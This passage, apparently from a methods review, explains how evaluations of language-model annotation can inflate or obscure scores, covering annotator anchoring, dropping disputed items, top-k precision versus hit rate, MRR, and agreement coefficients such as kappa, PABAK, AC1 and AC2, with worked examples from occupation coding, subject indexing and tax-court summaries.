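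Some of the extra agreement may also come from more accurate labels. An independent human judge relabelled 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the original judge had disagreed. On the from-scratch topics, this judge sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31%. Thakur and colleagues found that the original judges had sometimes missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage. A judge who sees the model's label might look again and find it. Correcting mistakes and deferring to the model both raise agreement, so we can't tell from the 72% figure how much each contributed.

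Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a controlled experiment that rules out differences in the material. They took 200 quotes from community conversations about COVID-19 in New York and had five crowd workers apply a codebook of 20 labels to each. Some groups worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a model. The researchers kept a label if at least three of the five people chose it, then scored the models against the result:

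| Model scored | F1 against people working alone | F1 against people shown its suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Both columns used the same quotes and the same model labels, and only the reference labels differed. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The suggestions also changed how the labels described the conversations. Workers on their own marked "Basing decisions on data" in four quotes, and those who saw GPT-4's suggestions marked it in 19.

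Agreement between people also rose. When the screen highlighted GPT-4's labels, all five workers chose 38% of them, compared with 8% when they worked without suggestions. A high agreement score therefore means little if all the raters saw the same suggestions. The suggestions didn't save the workers any time, although those who saw them also had an extra question to answer. The task was deliberately subjective, and Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists might resist suggestions better than crowd workers, so 0.32 is probably near the upper end of what anchoring adds.

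Some studies knowingly have annotators correct a model's labels instead of labeling from scratch. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators corrected a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 text fragments, and agreed with it 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers then tried having them label without seeing the model's answers, but went back to corrections for the remaining 160 fragments. Scores from those fragments measure how often people accept the model's labels, a standard that is easier to meet than choosing the same labels independently.

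### Keeping only the items the experts agreed on

A researcher can also skip adjudication and drop every disputed item. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) tested whether codebooks written for people also work as prompts. The three tasks used messages from economics experiments. One was to decide whether a message contained a promise, and the other two were to rate how many steps of strategic reasoning it showed. Two annotators had labelled each item independently, and the label counted as correct only if they agreed. With the full codebook as the prompt, the models agreed with these labels 82% to 88% of the time.

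That is a good result for the items on which two people agreed, but those items are easier. Nakamura and colleagues measured the difference by setting aside one of their three coders at a time. They called a text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, then compared each model with the coder they had set aside. In the seven studies where humans agreed most, the models matched that coder on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven studies, the figures were 81% and 65%.

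The effect on a score is simple to calculate. If the experts agree on a share s of the items, and the model scores A on those and B on the rest, then

score on all items = s × A + (1 − s) × B

If experts agree on 70% of the items (s = 0.7), and a model scores A = 0.89 on those and B = 0.66 on the rest, it scores 0.82 overall. Dropping the disputed 30% raises that to 0.89 without any change to the model. The gain is (1 − s) × (A − B), so for a given gap between A and B it is largest when experts disagree often, which is also when the reference labels most need checking.

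Dropping the items on which the two annotators disagree removes some that one expert mislabelled. It also avoids marking the model wrong for choosing one of two defensible labels, which doesn't measure much. But it leaves out the hard texts, just as the study of ChatGPT use did when it dropped its ambiguous conversations. The two annotators also agree on 100% of the remaining items by definition, so those items can't show whether a score of 82% to 88% is close to what a person would manage.

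In some fields, keeping only the items on which all experts agree would remove most of the data. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed ratings of software documentation on five-point scales. All three raters gave the same score to between 30% and 64% of code summaries, depending on the criterion and the programming language. For commit messages, the short notes that describe a change to a program, all six raters agreed on only 21% for one criterion and 8.5% for another. Unanimity gets rarer as raters are added, so under this rule, hiring more experts makes the test easier. In AsiaLymph, pairs of coding centres gave the same four-digit code to only about half the jobs. OPERAG's 42.6% includes the disputed jobs, because a third expert coded them.

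Dropping disputed items raises a score, but a strict voting rule can lower it if those items stay in. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the people who worked alone had chosen 40% of GPT-4's labels when a label needed three votes out of five, 24% when it needed four and 8% when it needed all five. The quotes were still in the set, but a label without enough votes counted as absent, so GPT-4 was marked wrong whenever it had suggested one.

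Items on which experts agree can still be hard for a model. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the model that did the labelling matched the two experts on 84% to 96% of the items on which they agreed, except for a four-way label describing what happened to a claim after the user challenged it. There, the match was 44.9%, rising to 85.2% when the researchers merged the four options into "kept" and "dropped". The model could usually tell whether a claim had been kept, but it often disagreed with the experts on the finer distinctions.

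## Top-1, top-2 and top-3 precision

A ranked list of answers shows whether the expert's label was the model's second choice or far from its top choices, which a single wrong answer can't show. For example, if the expert codes a bookkeeper as 3433 and the model lists that code second out of three, the model's answer counts as wrong under top-1 precision but correct under top-2.

Unfortunately, papers use "top-k precision" for two different quantities, and at k = 3 one can be three times the other.

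### Hit rate and precision at k

The top-k hit rate is the share of items whose reference label appears among the model's first k answers:

hit rate at k = items with the reference label in the first k answers / all items

Precision at k is the share of the first k answers that are correct, averaged over the items:

precision at k = average of (correct answers among the first k / k)

*TIGER* (2026), a paper on matching enzymes to chemical reactions, gives both formulas and notes that the hit rate is the same as top-k accuracy.

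Take the bookkeeper again. The list of three contains 3433, so it counts as 1 towards the hit rate at 3. It counts as only 1/3 towards precision at 3, because the other two codes are wrong. They have to be wrong, since the job has only one reference label. For any single-label task, then,

precision at k = hit rate at k / k

and precision at 3 can't exceed one third, even for a perfect model.

The maximum precision at k is higher for items with several reference labels. In *SemEval-2025 Task 5* (2025), a competition to assign subject headings to the records of a German technical library, a record averages about five correct headings. For a record with five, a system that found them all would have a precision at 10 of only 0.5. The organisers therefore ranked the systems by recall at k, the share of a record's correct headings that appear among the first k answers. With one reference label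 per item, recall at k equals the hit rate.

Readers can often tell which quantity a paper means. As k grows, precision usually falls, but the hit rate never does, because a longer list keeps everything in the shorter one. On a single-label task, a "top-3 precision" above 33.3% must be a hit rate.

The researcher also needs a rule for scoring lists that are empty, short or repetitive. *A self-learning scientific agent for X-ray diffraction* (2026), which tests a system that identifies crystal structures, removes duplicates from each list and counts an empty or invalid list as a miss. Dropping items with empty or invalid lists would raise the score, as dropping single unreadable replies does.

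### Where OPERAG put the expert's code

Langezaal and colleagues report how often the expert's code came first, second, third and so on, both in the order that the embedding search produced and after the language model had reranked the entries. After reranking, the expert's code stood first for 41.4% of jobs, second for 14.4% and third for 6.6%. Adding these up gives the hit rates:

| First k answers | Hit rate before reranking | Hit rate after reranking | Precision at k after reranking |
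| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 34.5% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 46.1% | 55.8% | 27.9% |
| 3 | 53.5% | 62.4% | 20.8% |
| 5 | 65.1% | 69.4% | 13.9% |

Reranking raised the top-1 hit rate by 6.9 points, the top-2 rate by 9.7 and the top-3 rate by 8.9, but the top-5 rate by only 4.3. Langezaal and colleagues call the improvement limited because of the top-5 result. However, reranking mostly moved the right code up within the top five, which doesn't change the top-5 hit rate.

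The 21-point gap between top-1 and top-3 covers jobs for which OPERAG found the right code but ranked a wrong one above it. The search step's own hit rate, 87.8% for its 30 entries, makes it possible to account for the rest:

| Position of the expert's code | Share of jobs |
| --- | --- |
| First | 41.4% |
| Second or third | 21.0% |
| Fourth or fifth | 7.0% |
| Among the 30 retrieved entries but not in the final five | 18.4% |
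| Not among the 30 | 12.2% |

Each row needs a different fix. Better ranking can't help with the last row, because the language model never received the right entry. The search often missed category 3439, administrative associate professionals not classified elsewhere, which makes up 4.9% of the jobs. People in this category tend to describe themselves in general terms such as "Director", which don't resemble the wording of the index entry. For the 18.4%, the model had the right entry in its prompt but left it out, so a better model or better ranking rules might help.

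A better ranker might also help with the 21.0%, but only if the job description contains enough information to decide. Bookkeepers and accounting clerks, for instance, differ in skill level, which people rarely state when they describe their job. If the text fits both codes equally well, even an excellent model will put the expert's code second about half the time. A large gap between top-1 and top-3 precision can therefore come from vague descriptions as well as poor ranking.

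OPERAG chooses its final code from a list of five, with an accuracy of 42.6%, only 1.2 points higher than taking the first code on the list. For 28% of jobs, the right code was on the list but not first, and OPERAG's final choice was correct for very few of these.

### Mean reciprocal rank

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) sums up the whole ranking in one number. Each item scores 1 if the reference label comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and so on, and 0 if it isn't on the list. MRR is the average of these scores. For OPERAG after reranking,

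MRR = 0.414 × 1 + 0.144 × 1/2 + 0.066 × 1/3 + 0.042 × 1/4 + 0.026 × 1/5 = 0.52

Before reranking it was 0.45.

MRR is convenient for comparing versions of one system, but very different systems can have the same value. Suppose system A puts the right label first for half the items and misses it for the rest, while system B always puts it second. Both have an MRR of 0.5. System A is better if the labels go straight into a dataset, because its top-1 rate is 50% and system B's is zero. System B is better if a person picks from the list, because its top-2 rate is 100% and system A's is 50%.

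MRR also depends only on the rank of the first correct answer. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, advises against it when several correct answers matter, as they do when an article needs five subject headings.

### What guessing would score

A program that picks k different categories at random from a taxonomy of K has a k/K chance of including the right one. For ISCO-88's 390 unit groups, that is 0.26% for top-1 and 0.77% for top-3. The chance is a little lower if the program can also guess the broader groups, which bring the total to 544 codes.

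The chance level matters most for small taxonomies. With four categories, random guessing has a top-3 hit rate of 75%. The invented table of bookkeepers, clerks and accountants has only three categories, so every model would have a top-3 hit rate of 100%.

With hundreds of categories, k/K is close to zero, so beating it shows very little. A stricter baseline is a program that always lists the most common categories. In AsiaLymph those are 6110 (7.1% of jobs), 5220 (shop salespersons, 5.2%) and 3439 (4.9%), so listing them for every job would give a top-3 hit rate of 17.2%. (The paper's count of 2,251 jobs for the largest category implies 6.2% instead of 7.1%, so the hit rate could be about a point lower.) OPERAG scores far higher, at 62.4%, even though it has no information about which codes are common.

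The reranking step needs its own baseline because it starts from 30 entries that include the expert's code for 87.8% of jobs. Shuffling those entries at random would put the expert's code in the top three for 8.8% of jobs (87.8% × 3/30).

### When experts judge the list itself

Raimondi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, report much higher numbers. MATCH labels scientific articles with concepts from a taxonomy of about 114,000, and the publisher MDPI has run it on more than two million of its articles. A search step collects candidate concepts, fixed rules remove unlikely or redundant ones, and a language model ranks up to ten of the rest.

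To test it, 22 experts judged 110 articles, ten for each pair of experts. They saw each article's title, abstract and keywords beside two lists of concepts, without knowing which version of MATCH had produced which list. One version used an open model on MDPI's own machines and the other used GPT-5.4 mini. The experts marked whether each concept was relevant, and were instructed to count a concept if it covered a topic of the article, even if they would have worded it differently.

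Precision at 1 was 95.9% for the first version and 94.5% for the second, and precision at 5 was about 89% for both. The study also gives the precision of each position on its own, which was about 95% for the first concept, 83% for the fifth, and 70% for the ninth and tenth. Precision at k averages over all positions up to k, so precision at 5 is higher than the precision of the fifth position alone.

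None of this can be compared with OPERAG's 41.4% or 20.8%, for three reasons.

The maximum possible precision at 5 differs between MATCH and OPERAG. An article can have many relevant concepts, so MATCH's precision at 5 could reach 100%. OPERAG's can't exceed 20%, because each job has one expert code and so at most one of the five predictions can be correct.

The experts also had an easier task than AsiaLymph's coders. They only decided whether a concept fitted, while the coders had to choose a code from the whole classification without seeing OPERAG's suggestions. An expert might well accept the suggestion "accounting and bookkeeping clerks" for a bookkeeper, but it counts as wrong in the comparison with AsiaLymph.

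The formulas also differ when a list has fewer than k items. If MATCH returns only two concepts and both are relevant, Raimondi and colleagues divide by two, and precision at 5 is 1.0. The formula in *TIGER* always divides by five, which gives 0.4. Under Raimondi and colleagues' rule, a system can raise its score by returning only the concepts it is most confident in.

*SemEval-2025 Task 5* shows how much precision can depend on whether suggestions are compared with existing labels or judged directly by experts. One system, DNB-AI, had a precision at 5 of 0.25 against the headings librarians had already assigned. Librarians then reviewed the systems' suggestions for 122 records and marked each suggestion correct, technically correct but irrelevant, or incorrect. DNB-AI's precision at 5 was 0.53 when only "correct" counted and 0.74 when the middle category counted too. Some of the difference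 could come from the smaller sample, but other headings usually fit a record besides those already assigned.

Judging also changed the order of the systems. The previous winner, Annif, fell to fourth place, and DNB-AI rose from fourth to first even though its recall at 5 dropped from 0.47 to 0.34. According to *Annif at SemEval-2025 Task 5* (2025), the organisers calculated recall after adding every suggestion that the librarians accepted, from any system, to the set of correct headings. Each system then had more headings to find.

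MATCH's recall of 96% is probably too high. Its experts could name missing concepts, but nobody can search 114,000 concepts from memory, so they probably overlooked many.

MATCH's score of 97% for the order of its list is also less impressive than it looks. The measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain, gives a relevant concept 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third, and divides the total by the same list's total in its best order. If eight of ten concepts are relevant, even the worst order, with both irrelevant concepts at the top, scores 74%.

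The two experts in each pair judged the same lists separately, which makes it possible to set precision beside agreement. Here are six of the eleven pairs:

| Field | Precision at 5, MDPI's own machines | Precision at 5, GPT-5.4 mini | Concepts on which the two experts agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biochemistry | 98.0% | 97.0% | 88% |
| History | 97.0% | 97.0% | 87% |
| Materials science, second pair | 93.0% | 95.0% | 83% |
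| Physics | 85.0% | 75.0% | 72% |
| Materials science, first pair | 79.0% | 78.0% | 66% |
| Mathematics | 81.0% | 80.8% | 55% |
| All eleven pairs | 88.7% | 88.9% | 76% |

The mathematicians agreed on 55% of concepts, compared with the 50% expected from two people tossing coins. On an agreement score where coin-tossing gets 0, mathematics scored 0.09 and biochemistry 0.77. Precision tends to be lower where the experts disagree more, so Raimondi and colleagues suggest that some of the low precision scores reflect disputes about relevance as well as bad labels. The 14 to 17 point difference in precision between the two pairs of materials science experts supports this a little, though the pairs also judged different articles.

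Over the full lists, the average expert accepted about 82% of the concepts, and the two experts disagreed on 24%. Both therefore accepted about 70%, and at least one accepted about 94%. MATCH's precision could be anywhere between these two figures, depending on how many experts have to approve a concept. All the experts were MDPI employees, and Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' familiarity with the publisher's articles may have influenced their judgements.

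### Choosing k by what happens next

If a person will choose from the model's suggestions, the top-3 hit rate is the right measure, because a correct code in third place is still useful. Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2025), in *OPERAS decision support system versus manual job coding*, tested this approach with OPERAS, an older system trained on expert-coded jobs. OPERAS shows a menu of three suggested codes, which the coder can overwrite.

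Five experienced French coders each coded one set of 326 job descriptions by hand and a second set, of similar difficulty, with OPERAS. The median time per job was 60.6 seconds by hand and 38.0 seconds with OPERAS. With OPERAS, the coders also agreed more often with the codes that other experts had already given the jobs. At the most detailed level of the occupation codes, kappa was 0.57 to 0.60 by hand and 0.61 to 0.65 with OPERAS. The coders corrected between 34% and 44% of the occupation codes that OPERAS suggested.

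When a person picks a label from the list, their accuracy depends on the hit rate and on how well they choose. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) compares two imaginary people. One always recognises the right label if it's on the list, so their accuracy equals the hit rate. The other picks from the list at random, so their accuracy is the hit rate divided by the length of the list, which for a single-label task is precision at k. With OPERAG's lists of three, the first person would be right for 62.4% of jobs and the second for 20.8%.

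Most people are somewhere in between. Someone who recognises the right code half the time and otherwise picks at random would code 41.6% of jobs correctly, almost the same as OPERAG's first answer without human checking. Real coders probably do better, because they can favour the first suggestion when unsure and can type in a code that isn't on the list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that researchers still understand little about how people use such lists, and warns against drawing general conclusions from any single experiment, a caution that also applies to a trial with five coders.

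A larger k always raises the hit rate, but it also gives people a longer list to read. Ding and colleagues give an extreme example, using photographs of 1,081 plant species and lists of varying length. Lists averaging 1.57 species contained the right one about 90% of the time, but for 421 species, mostly rare ones, they contained it less than half the time. Requiring a 90% hit rate for each species fixed this, but the lists then averaged 780 species, too many for anyone to read. Adjusting the scores in favour of rare species produced lists averaging 2.57 species and reduced the number of species with hit rates below 50% to 180. An overall top-3 hit rate can hide the same problem in occupation coding, so it should be reported with an average of the hit rates for each category, as macro-F1 does for F1 scores.

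If no one will check the labels, only top-1 precision matters. When a program sends OPERAG's codes straight to a job exposure matrix, the second and third choices are not used, so the relevant figure is the final accuracy of 42.6%. The top-3 rate of 62.4% also can't be compared with the rate at which human coders agree, because each coder gives only one code.

Many coding tools combine the two uses. They attach a confidence score to each code, accept the codes above a threshold such as 95%, and send the others to an expert. Langezaal and colleagues cite estimates that this would save 19.7% to 55.7% of the work. This approach requires calibrated scores, meaning that codes with a score of 95% are correct about 95% of the time. OPERAG doesn't provide confidence scores, and calibrating them would take a sample of expert-coded jobs. The five French coders had an automatic option but checked every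 suggestion themselves.

With a threshold, the researcher needs the top-1 rate for the accepted jobs and the top-3 rate for the others, and the overall rates don't show either. Suppose a system with OPERAG's overall hit rates accepted a fifth of the jobs and got 95% of those right. Among the jobs left for the experts, the first suggestion would be right 28% of the time and the top three would include the right code about 54% of the time, compared with 41.4% and 62.4% for all jobs.

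## Measuring how far raters agree

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items that two raters put in the same category:

percent agreement = items with the same label from both raters / all items

This is the formula for accuracy, except that neither rater's label counts as the right one, so it works for two experts, an expert and a model, or two models.

Percent agreement is hard to interpret when one category is much more common than the rest. Suppose two experts answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a job involved manual work, about two sets of 100 jobs (the counts are invented):

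| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say yes | 45 | 85 |
| Both say no | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |

Each expert said yes to 90 of the 100 jobs in the skewed set. Someone who said yes to every job without reading it would also match either expert 90% of the time.

### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to correct for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

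kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would match if each used the categories at the same rates but assigned them without looking at the items. It is calculated by multiplying the two raters' shares for each category and adding up the products. In the balanced set, both experts said yes half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the skewed set, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

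Kappa is negative when the raters agree less often than chance would predict. The formula also works with more than two categories. In the invented table of bookkeepers, clerks and accountants, the expert and the model agree on 82% of jobs and chance agreement is 45.6%, so kappa is 0.67.

With hundreds of categories, chance agreement is usually tiny, so correcting for it hardly changes the score. If two coders agree on half of their four-digit occupation codes and chance agreement is 2%, kappa is 0.49.

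### Weighted kappa for ordered categories

Plain kappa ignores the size of a mismatch. For ordered scales, such as the 0-to-2 rubric for students' study goals, weighted kappa gives each mismatch a penalty that grows with its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of steps between the two scores. With quadratic weights, it is that number squared, so scores two steps apart get four times the penalty of scores one step apart.

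Here are two invented pairs of raters who scored 100 goals each. All four raters gave 30 zeros, 40 ones and 30 twos.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same score | 70 | 70 |
| One step apart | 28 | 12 |
| Two steps apart | 2 | 18 |
| Plain kappa | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A weighted kappa means little unless the paper reports the weights, because the researcher chooses them and the choice changes the result. Occupation codes have no order, so they need unweighted kappa.

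### Three or more raters

Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, extends the idea to any fixed number of raters. It uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but calculates both parts differently:

- **Observed agreement.** For each item, take the share of pairs of raters who agree, then average over the items. If two of three experts choose the same category, one pair in three agrees, so the item scores 1/3.
- **Chance agreement.** Pool the labels from all the raters, work out each category's share, and add up the squares of the shares.

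Suppose three experts all agree on 76 of 100 yes-or-no items and split two to one on the other 24, and 60% of all their labels are yes. Observed agreement is 0.76 + 0.24 / 3 = 0.84, chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.67. Some papers report the 76% as the observed agreement, and others report the 84%.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

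Alpha can be used when each expert labelled only part of the sample, though it leaves out items that only one person labelled. It can also use penalties for ordered categories, as weighted kappa does. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of Kilem Gwet's handbook on rater agreement, shows that with two raters and no missing labels, alpha is Scott's pi (the two-rater version of Fleiss' kappa) with the observed agreement moved slightly towards 1. For the skewed set, this raises the observed agreement from 0.90 to 0.9005 and the coefficient from 0.444 to 0.447.

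Researchers can calculate agreement separately at each level of a tree-shaped taxonomy. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) had three models independently sort software engineering material into taxonomies, including some built by human researchers. In a human-built taxonomy of quantum software issues, alpha fell from 0.53 at the top level to 0.49, 0.45 and 0.43 at the three levels below. In another, of semantic errors in computer code, it rose slightly from 0.56 to 0.57. Percent agreement can't rise at lower levels, because raters who choose the same narrow category have also chosen the same broad one, but alpha can because it corrects for chance agreement, which also falls.

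### Why skewed categories lower kappa

The experts disagreed on 10 jobs in each set of 100, but kappa was 0.80 for the balanced set and 0.44 for the skewed set. In the balanced set, chance agreement is 50%, so the experts could exceed it by up to 50 points, and they did so by 40. In the skewed set, chance agreement is 82%, so they could exceed it by only 18 points, and they did so by 8.

This reflects a real difference between the sets. Each expert said no to ten of the skewed jobs, and they agreed on only five of those. Calculating agreement separately for each category makes this visible:

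agreement on a category = 2 × items both raters put there / (first rater's total + second rater's total)

This gives 94% for yes and 50% for no on the skewed set, and 90% for both on the balanced set. The lower kappa is a useful warning if the researcher cares about the rare category.

But kappa can also fall even if the raters are just as accurate. Suppose two experts each mislabel a random 5% of items, independently of each other. They agree on 90.5% of items, whatever share of the items are truly yes. But their kappa is 0.81 if half the items are truly yes, and 0.61 if 90% are. Kappas from a random sample and a balanced sample of the same collection are therefore not comparable, even with the same experts and codebook.

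Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and have proposed several measures to avoid it.

### PABAK

PABAK stands for prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa. It fixes chance agreement at one half, as if both raters were tossing coins. For two categories, it is

PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

It is 0.80 for both sets of jobs. The MATCH mathematicians' 0.09, for agreeing on 55% of concepts, is on the same coin-tossing scale. With K categories, chance agreement becomes 1/K:

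(observed agreement − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

The result depends only on percent agreement and the number of categories, so it adds no information to them. It also rises when the taxonomy includes categories that nobody uses. Gwet's handbook dismisses this objection on the grounds that adding dummy categories to raise the score is cheating, but a large taxonomy has the same effect without any cheating. If nearly all the jobs in a study fall into two of ISCO-88's 390 unit groups, the formula still puts chance agreement at 1/390, or 0.26%.

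### AC1

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced AC1 as a more stable alternative to kappa. It rests on the idea that raters guess on some items and are certain about the others, so only the guesses can produce lucky matches. For two categories, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. A lucky match requires at least one rater to guess, and a guess matches the other rater's label half the time. Chance agreement is therefore half the probability that someone guesses.
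2. Nobody can observe that probability, so Gwet approximates it from the mix of labels. If π is the average share of yes labels, the approximation is 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when the labels are evenly split and close to 0 when nearly all are the same.
3. Chance agreement is half of that, or 2π(1 − π).

For K categories and any number of raters, the formula is

chance agreement = sum of π(1 − π) over the categories / (K − 1)

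and the rest of the calculation is the same as for kappa. In the balanced set, chance agreement is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.80. In the skewed set, chance agreement is only 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.88.

The choice of measure barely matters when the categories are fairly even. In one of the handbook's examples, two raters agreed on 75 of 100 people, with one rater putting 55 people in the first category and the other putting 40 there. Kappa is 0.51, and Scott's pi, AC1 and the two-category PABAK formula all give 0.50.

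The argument for AC1 is that kappa subtracts too much for chance agreement. Cohen's formula gives the agreement expected from two raters who label every item independently of each other. Experts who agree on 90% of items plainly don't label that way, and according to the handbook, the formula then "does not have any particular meaning".

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1 subtracts the wrong quantity. If two raters each say yes with probability π, independently, the first says yes and the second no with probability π(1 − π), and the reverse is equally likely. They therefore disagree with probability 2π(1 − π), which is the value AC1 subtracts as chance agreement. As the labels become more skewed, independent raters agree more often, but AC1 subtracts less.

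Vach and Gerke test the measures on two raters who both say yes 90% of the time. The two lower rows show the results when the raters answer independently of each other and when they disagree as often as possible. PABAK is added for comparison:

| Raters | Percent agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced set | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Skewed set | 90% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
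| 90% yes, independent | 82% | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 90% yes, as little agreement as possible | 80% | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

An AC1 of 0.76 looks respectable, but these raters never say no to the same item.

In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators judged whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three gave the same answer for 84% of the trials, yet kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues concluded that kappa was misleading and that AC1 might always be the better choice.

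Their counts point the other way. The first evaluator put four trials in the community group, the second put none there and the third put six. The three were not unanimous on nine trials, so the first and third can have agreed on only one community trial. A kappa near zero is a fair description of how well these evaluators identified such trials. (AC1 came out higher than the 84% only because the 84% counts unanimous trials. Pairs of evaluators agreed 89% of the time, and no chance-corrected score can exceed the agreement it starts from.)

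Kappa is not a good measure of the experts' skill, because it changes with the mix of items. Reporting the raw counts, with agreement for each category, avoids this problem. People choose kappa partly out of habit. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, attributes some of its popularity to the lack of alternatives in statistical software.

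### YouTube comments with 84% agreement and a kappa of 0.30

Ribeiro and Zutshi (2026), in *Self-Reported Health Outcomes in Metabolic Health YouTube Comments*, wrote a rule-based program to find comments in which viewers of videos about low-carbohydrate diets said their health had improved. A human coder checked 500 comments the program picked out. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then coded 472 of them as second raters, and the other 28 served as examples in the prompt. Because the program had already selected these comments, about 90% of them did report an improvement.

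| Question | Raters | Percent agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the comment report an improvement? | Human and GPT-4o | 83.7% | 0.30 |
| | Human and GPT-4.1 | 87.0% | 0.33 |
| | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 94.3% | 0.77 |
| Is it about the writer's own health? | Human and GPT-4o | 98.1% | 0.66 |
| | Human and GPT-4.1 | 99.4% | 0.84 |

An agreement of 83.7% and a kappa of 0.30 imply chance agreement of about 77%. Ribeiro and Zutshi attribute the low kappas to this skew in the labels. Skew is part of the explanation, but the second question was even more skewed, with about 98% of comments in one category, and its kappas were much higher. Each disagreement lowers kappa more when labels are skewed, but kappa can still be high if the raters agree on the rare cases.

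The human and GPT-4o often rejected different comments. The published figures imply that the human rejected roughly 45 and GPT-4o roughly 80, with about 25 rejected by both. GPT-4o therefore missed nearly half of the human's rejections and added about 55 of its own. PABAK would be 0.67 and AC1 about 0.79, both high enough that this disagreement would be easy to miss.

Ribeiro and Zutshi also report a prevalence index of 0.892 with the kappa of 0.30. The usual index is the gap between the number of "both yes" and "both no" items, as a share of all items. It can't exceed the percent agreement, so theirs must be a different measure.

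A kappa of 0.77 between the two models doesn't show that either is right, although the paper presents this agreement as its strongest evidence of reliability. Both models come from OpenAI and received the same prompt with the same 28 examples, so they could easily share mistakes.

### AC2 and a scale where nearly everything scores 5

AC2 is AC1 with partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, two scores one point apart earn 1 − (1/4)² = 0.94 of a full match. If T is the sum of the credits over all K × K combinations of scores, then

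chance agreement = T × sum of π(1 − π) / (K × (K − 1))

and observed agreement is the average credit.

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used AC2 to check expert ratings of a system that summarises Italian tax-court judgments. The system uses a language model to split each judgment into its legal issues, and records the facts, the law and the outcome for each. Two experts with PhDs in tax law independently rated its output on 28 issues, from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. Here are three of them:

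| Criterion | Same score | Within one point | Kappa, quadratic weights | AC2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How general the issue is | 64.3% | 92.9% | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Legal language of the issue | 89.3% | 100% | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Form of the summary | 78.6% | 100% | −0.11 | 0.98 |

AC2 was 0.93 or higher on all nine criteria. Kappa ranged from −0.11 to 0.74 on eight of them and was undefined on the ninth, where both experts gave every issue a 5. Piccioli and colleagues call kappa unstable here and rely on AC2.

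The average scores for the form of the summary explain the kappa of −0.11. The first expert gave four summaries a 4, the second gave a 4 to two others, and every other score was a 5. With so few low scores, one shared 4 would have made kappa positive, so Piccioli and colleagues are right not to read much into the negative value.

But an AC2 of 0.93 isn't strong evidence of agreement either. Two raters who ignored the text and tossed a coin to choose between 4 and 5 would give the same score half the time. Their average credit would be 0.97 and chance agreement would be 0.47, giving an AC2 of 0.94. The ratings do show that both experts thought highly of the output, but there were too few low scores to show whether they would agree on which outputs were worse.

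AC2 isn't high in every study. Nakashima and colleagues used it, also with quadratic weights, when people and models rated 11 taxonomies from 1 to 5 on 12 criteria. AC2 was 0.59 between the two human raters and about −0.15 between Llama 4 Maverick and each of them.

### Jaccard overlap for several labels

For multi-label tasks, Jaccard overlap measures how much of two raters' combined list they share:

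Jaccard overlap = labels that both raters gave / labels that at least one rater gave

For lists of three and four skills with two in common, the combined list has five skills and the overlap is 2/5, or 0.40. F1 for the same lists is higher, at 4/7 or 0.57, because it counts the shared labels twice:

F1 = 2 × Jaccard / (1 + Jaccard)

Jaccard overlap and F1 always rank pairs of lists in the same order, but a Jaccard overlap of 0.80 means much closer agreement than an F1 of 0.80.

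The tax-court experts also listed the legal issues in 20 judgments themselves. The first found 47 issues and the second found 37, all of which were on the first expert's list. Their F1 was 88.1%, and their Jaccard overlap works out to 37/47, or 78.7%.

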